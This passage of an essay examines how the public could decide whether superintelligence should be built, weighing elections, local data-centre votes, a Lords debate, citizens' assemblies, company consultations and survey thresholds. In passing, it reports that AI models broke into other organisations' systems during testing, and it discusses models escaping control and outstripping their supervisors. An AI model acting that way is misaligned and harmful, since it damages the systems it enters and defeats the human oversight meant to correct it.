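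A deliberative poll on superintelligence could do that and also test the theory that the public lacks only information. The organisers might give one random group the briefing alone and another the briefing followed by discussion, then survey both again six months later. If the briefing alone made people want a ban and they still wanted one after six months, ControlAI would have strong evidence for its approach. If opinion moved only after discussion, adverts would be a poor substitute for it. The briefing would be hard to write, because the two sides disagree about whether a 10 per cent chance of extinction is a cautious estimate or made up.

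## How a public decision could be made

A deliberative poll could show what people think about superintelligence once they have heard both sides, but nobody would have to act on the result. A public decision needs a procedure that turns opinions into an instruction. Elections, local referendums, parliaments, citizens' assemblies and company consultations have all dealt with AI in recent years. They differ in who takes part, what information participants get, what options they have, whether the result is binding, and whether it comes before anyone builds the AI system.

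| Procedure | Who took part | Their information | Their choice | Binding? | Before building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US midterm elections, 2026 | American voters | News and campaign adverts | Candidates | Yes, on who holds office | Only for future systems |
| 41 local votes on data centres, 2026 | Residents | Mostly local arguments about power, water and noise | Allowing or restricting buildings | All but nine | Usually |
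| House of Lords debate, 2026 | Ten peers and a minister | Their own research and campaigners' briefings | None, as there was no vote | No | Yes |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | 40 residents picked by lottery | Expert evidence | Proposals they wrote themselves | No | No, mostly about AI already in use |
| Anthropic's consultation, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Very little | Rules for a chatbot | No | No |

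None of these procedures asked a representative group whether anyone should build superintelligence and then held somebody to the answer.

### What the midterms decided

In November 2026 American voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Democrats won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44. The firm thought AI was a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, but the firm did not list superintelligence among the campaign issues.

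Analysts disagree about how many votes AI moved. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI ranked last among the factors behind people's votes, at 1 per cent. But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Some commentators read such results the way Reason (2026) did in its headline, *It was a data center election after all*.

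Both figures can be right, because Buchanan was apparently reporting people's main reason, while voters in an exit poll can call several things a major factor. Someone who voted mainly because of prices but also disliked data centres would be among the 56 per cent but not the 1 per cent. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also gives a figure of over half, but American networks have shared exit-poll interviews in past elections, so this may not be a separate finding.

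An issue can matter to people without changing how they vote. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats. It also found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped Democrats win. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centres. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view fits the evidence better, because nobody has shown that many people switched sides over AI.

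Campaign groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups favouring regulation and $27.9 million from industry groups. Two of the pro-regulation groups targeted a total of 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Some of them might have lost anyway in such a lopsided election year.

Even if the issue of AI had swayed millions of votes, the election result would not show what voters wanted done about AI, because each candidate offers a bundle of policies. If people care equally about three issues and vote for the party they agree with on most of them, a party can win even though most voters prefer its opponent's policy on every issue.

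| Share of voters | Prefer on AI | Prefer on health care | Prefer on taxes | Vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | Party A | Party B | Party B | Party B |
| 20 per cent | Party B | Party A | Party B | Party B |
| 20 per cent | Party B | Party B | Party A | Party B |
| 40 per cent | Party A | Party A | Party A | Party A |

A party can win an election by 60 to 40 even if 60 per cent of voters prefer its opponent on each of three issues, such as AI, health care and taxes. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Real results are rarely this extreme, but winners routinely claim support for policies that decided few people's votes. Trahan (2026), a Democratic member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will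 Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different types of Democrats won, with little consensus among them.

The election may still matter a great deal for frontier AI. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Democrats would need about five Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. They would also need President Trump's signature, because they fall well short of the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto. The new Congress first meets in January, and Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model until that month, so the law would probably come too late to stop the pretraining from starting.

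### Votes on data centres

On the day of the midterms, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that would have permitted or endorsed data centres. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. People's tendency to agree with whatever a pollster reads out can't explain these results, because voters opposed data centres whether that required a yes or a no vote.

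These votes have several advantages for deciding about buildings. Most were binding, came before construction and offered a clear choice. They are also easy to call. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a vote on each of two bond issues, together worth up to $55 billion. The vote was due on 1 December, but McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, notes that it was about the financing and not directly about whether the data centres would go ahead.

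Votes on data centres are a poor guide to what people think about superintelligence. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land and noise, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described data centres as "soulless" buildings where nobody works. When he told them that data centres power satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those already seemed to be working fine.

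Someone can hold all these views and still be delighted by superintelligence. A voter who is terrified of it might still support a data centre because they think the company would otherwise build in the next county and pay its taxes there. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose sharply in 2026, but the same people became no more pessimistic about AI. The places that voted also aren't a representative sample of the country. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and towns mostly vote on data centres when somebody wants to build one.

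The votes are somewhat related to fears about AI. At the event Mills reported on, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, said that broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centres. The votes could also slow frontier AI without anyone having voted to slow it. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

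Setting the threshold for a public vote in advance, as one of the Ohio measures does, would also be useful for AI itself. Grove City now requires voters' approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power, or half a million gallons of water a day. This means nobody has to argue later about whether a particular project is big enough to need a vote.

A few countries have held national votes on a technology. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to switch on their first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf. They rejected it by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, and it never operated. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has extended several times. So voters can stop a technology that engineers know how to build. Austria could safely wait until the power station was complete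 because it is harmless without fuel. But AI models have broken into other organisations' systems during testing, so a vote held between training and release might come too late.

### The House of Lords

Britain's House of Lords discussed superintelligence four times in less than four weeks. Westminster Brief records that on 8 January 2026 a peer urged the government to prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. On 26 January, in reply to another question, the government said that people still debated whether superintelligence was achievable, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Parallel Parliament (2026) reports that on 3 February a government spokesman, Lord Leong, told the House that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030.

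The fullest discussion took place on 29 January, when the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked about plans for an international moratorium. Ten peers spoke before the minister replied, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. Five supported a moratorium or a prohibition. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible while President Trump was in office, and the other four doubted that one would work or did not want one.

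Hunt's most interesting precedent was the committee on fertility treatment led by Baroness Warnock in the 1980s. It proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days at a time when, Hunt said, scientists could keep embryos alive for only two. Parliament later made the limit law. So legislators can restrict a technology before it exists, which supporters of a moratorium need to show. The comparison is limited because a 14-day rule is easy to measure, whereas there is no agreed test for superintelligence. A foreign laboratory that broke the embryo rule would also have put nobody in Britain at risk.

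Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and asked the government to consider giving the AI Security Institute legal power to test companies' models. The Conservative Lord Markham argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, and that North Korea or al-Qaeda might develop it first if the West restricted itself. Al-Qaeda seems unlikely to do so while frontier AI needs data centres so large that towns vote on them, though better methods could reduce that need. Markham was also arguing against a one-sided moratorium, whereas Hunt had asked about an international one.

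The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not promise a moratorium or a law. She defended the government's policy of regulating most AI at the point of use, through existing regulators. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones had already objected that this could not work for superintelligence, because regulators couldn't control the use of something cleverer than they are. Peers don't vote at the end of this kind of debate.

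Most members of the House of Lords are unelected, and two of the speakers thanked ControlAI for its support, so the debate was not a decision by the public. But it brought out the disagreement about enforcement far better than an opinion poll could, and Parliament can turn its conclusions into law. Alex Sobel's bill in the House of Commons would do that for superintelligence if it passed.

### Citizens' assemblies

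A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery to mirror the population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. One of the clearest examples on AI took place in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025. The organisers, led by the EPFL AI Center at a technical university in Lausanne, obtained 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 and over from the national statistics office. They surveyed 734 residents and brought together 40, who produced 20 proposals, mainly about privacy, transparency and human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*.

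The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that the members worried most about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. These are sensible concerns about AI that people already use, but they have little bearing on whether anyone should build superintelligence. The organisers call the report a compass for policymakers, who don't have to follow it.

Forty people are also too few to measure public opinion. A random group of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 points. If its members voted 24 to 16 for a proposal, another lottery could have produced a majority against it. Assemblies are better suited to working out what people will accept once they have heard one another's reasons. Xiyue (2026), who admires assemblies, writes in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that their supporters must look closely at which decisions suit them. Members are well placed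 to discuss how large a risk of a model escaping control would be worth taking, though they can't work out how large that risk is.

The effect of a citizens' assembly depends heavily on what politicians do with its advice. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the abortion law, the government held a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but then weakened or dropped many of them. A university organised the Swiss assembly on AI, and no referendum was planned to follow it.

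Some academics want a more permanent body. A stakeholder meeting in Edinburgh in March 2026 led to a University of Edinburgh report, *Governing the Future*. Its main proposal to the British government is a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, according to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. A standing assembly could return to the subject as the models changed, whereas a report from a single series of meetings soon goes out of date. Before the assembly met, the government would still need to promise a response or, preferably, a vote in Parliament.

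### Companies that ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans suggested rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. The researchers turned the popular ones into a constitution and trained a model to follow it. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own rules.

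The advice had a small effect. Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. But a small internal team, with input from Claude and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

Also in 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 that applied, to develop "democratic inputs to AI", meaning ways for the public to influence how models behave. Landemore advised the programme and complains that it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

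The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own deliberative process, objects that both projects took the technology for granted. OpenAI asked how systems like its own could improve democracy, not how to develop those systems democratically, and it kept all the power to decide. Anthropic's participants could ask for a chatbot that admits when it doesn't know something, but not for the company to stop training more powerful ones. The institute also thinks these participants got too little information, citing contributions such as "AI should be more convenient".

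The criticism is fair but limited. A company that consults people about how a chatbot should behave hasn't promised them anything more, and the chatbot's behavior matters when hundreds of millions of people use it. The consultation does harm if the company, or anyone else, later presents it as public consent to frontier AI. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the institute quotes, would instead put the effort into democratizing government agencies, which can at least order a company to act.

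Landemore wants to revive these consultations on a vast scale. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and no government can reach so many people at once. Under this plan, chatbots would ask their users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The answers would produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions. If there was time, citizens' assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible.

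Landemore admits that users aren't representative and that models may distort what they summarise. *The Economist* compared 25 models with the World Values Survey and found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. The first stage would leave out people who refuse to use AI, who are probably among its strongest opponents. A company's own product would also be interviewing people about whether to restrict that company. A public body could reduce the last two problems by writing the questions, publishing the answers and surveying non-users separately.

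### Deciding for the whole world

Pollsters can get close to surveying the world. In most years Gallup interviews about 1,000 people in each of more than 140 countries, and a big country doesn't need a larger random sample than a small one. But some governments forbid certain questions, and people under a dictatorship may not answer honestly. No organisation could hold a binding vote on that scale.

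Several people have proposed a global citizens' assembly instead. An article in Fortune (2023) described one that would agree on the limits of AI and a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies wrote detailed policies. The Living Library, a website on innovation in governance, lists alternatives that include dialogues spread around the world and adding AI to deliberations on other subjects. An earlier global assembly, on climate change, brought together about 100 people chosen by lottery in 2021 and presented its conclusions at the United Nations climate summit, which was free to disregard them. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe was unusually large, with four panels of 200 citizens and 700,000 participants in its events, but that was still only about one European in 640.

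Landemore concedes that no court could enforce a global AI constitution. Governments might still invoke it, as they do the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint research or to chips. These penalties might work against a small country that imports its chips, but the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, would be the hardest to punish.

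A refusal to build also works differently from a decision to build. If one country builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, everyone is exposed, whereas a ban protects people only if every country capable of building it refuses. Suppose that five countries could do so and that each has an 80 per cent chance of voting no. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is

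0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

At least one country would go ahead about two times in three, even though each electorate would be much more likely to refuse than to agree. The numbers are invented, and real countries would influence one another, particularly through a treaty. Still, the calculation shows why many advocates treat national votes as a step towards an international agreement. An American vote would have the most effect, because it would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A British ban could stop work at Google DeepMind's London offices but not in a data centre in Texas.

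### A test of public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep a ban in place until there was "strong public buy-in", but it does not define that phrase. A definition would have to specify how much support is enough, what to ask people, what they should know first and how often to ask them. These choices can change the outcome. In 2004 a citizens' assembly of about 160 people in British Columbia recommended a new voting system. In a referendum the next year, 57.7 per cent of voters supported it, but it failed because the government had required 60 per cent.

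In 2009 the province voted again on almost the same proposal. The first ballot had asked whether voters accepted the assembly's recommendation, while the second asked them to choose between the old system and the new one. This time the government also paid for campaigns on both sides. Support fell to 39 per cent. Supporters and opponents of reform could each claim one of the two results as the will of the people.

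Suppose a government borrowed the 60 per cent threshold and decided that superintelligence would have strong public buy-in when that share of adults supported building it. Some people would think this too high and others far too low, for the same reasons as in the world vote on a 10 per cent risk of extinction. The government would also have to decide whether to count people who aren't sure. If 45 per cent were in favour, 40 per cent against and 15 per cent unsure, support would be 45 per cent of all adults but 53 per cent of those with an opinion, so the choice would change the result under a simple majority rule.

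If the government used a survey instead of a referendum, it would have to allow for error. With 1,000 people and a design effect like Annenberg's, the margin of error at 60 per cent is about 4 points. About 64 per cent of respondents would therefore have to be in favour before anyone could be confident that true support was at least 60 per cent. A sample of 10,000 would reduce the margin to just over 1 point, which would be well worth the money for a decision this important.

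Somebody then has to write the question, and the AI Policy Institute's two questions about a ban showed how much the alternatives offered can change the result. The fairest question would ask directly whether companies should be allowed to build superintelligence now, later under stated conditions, or never. But the government would then have to decide whether "later" counts as support. The question should also mention the risk, and any figure it gave would be controversial. People who read that experts put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent would probably answer differently from people who read that experts disagree.

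A briefing from both sides would help voters. Before national votes, the Swiss government sends every voter a booklet that includes the proposers' arguments. A booklet on superintelligence would need evidence that companies now keep secret, such as the material Anthropic removed from METR's report. An independent panel could read this evidence in confidence and summarise it. A citizens' assembly could study the subject for much longer than ordinary voters, and might reach a different conclusion. British Columbia handled this by having the assembly make the proposal and the voters decide on it, which seems reasonable.

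Finally, the government would have to decide how often to ask. A company that needs only one favourable survey will get one eventually. Say that true support stays at 58 per cent and that a survey of 1,000 people passes the test whenever it finds 60 per cent or more. Each survey then has about a 16 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the government runs one every three months for three years, the chance that at least one of the 12 passes is

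1 − 0.84¹² ≈ 0.88.

Requiring two passes in a row would reduce this to about 23 per cent, and adding the margin of error to the threshold would reduce it much further. Supporters of superintelligence could object that such rules make approval very hard to win, and that people will die while the surveys continue. That is true, and a government could respond by setting the number and dates of the surveys in advance.

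People should also be able to change their minds. A government could ask for fresh approval before each major step, using a measurable threshold like Grove City's 20 megawatts. The European Union's AI Act already uses one for other purposes, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. But better methods let companies build stronger models with the same computing power, so a threshold based on computing alone would miss more of the dangerous models over time. Regulators would have to add tests of what models can do, and companies would have to report internal models that reached the threshold.

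Repeating a vote stops being useful once a superintelligence exists. Legislatures can safely delegate power to central banks and regulators because they can monitor these bodies and take the power back. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this arrangement may fail when the body holding power is far more capable than its supervisors. A 60 per cent vote to build superintelligence could therefore be the last vote to have any effect, which is a reason to set a higher threshold for building it than for postponing it.
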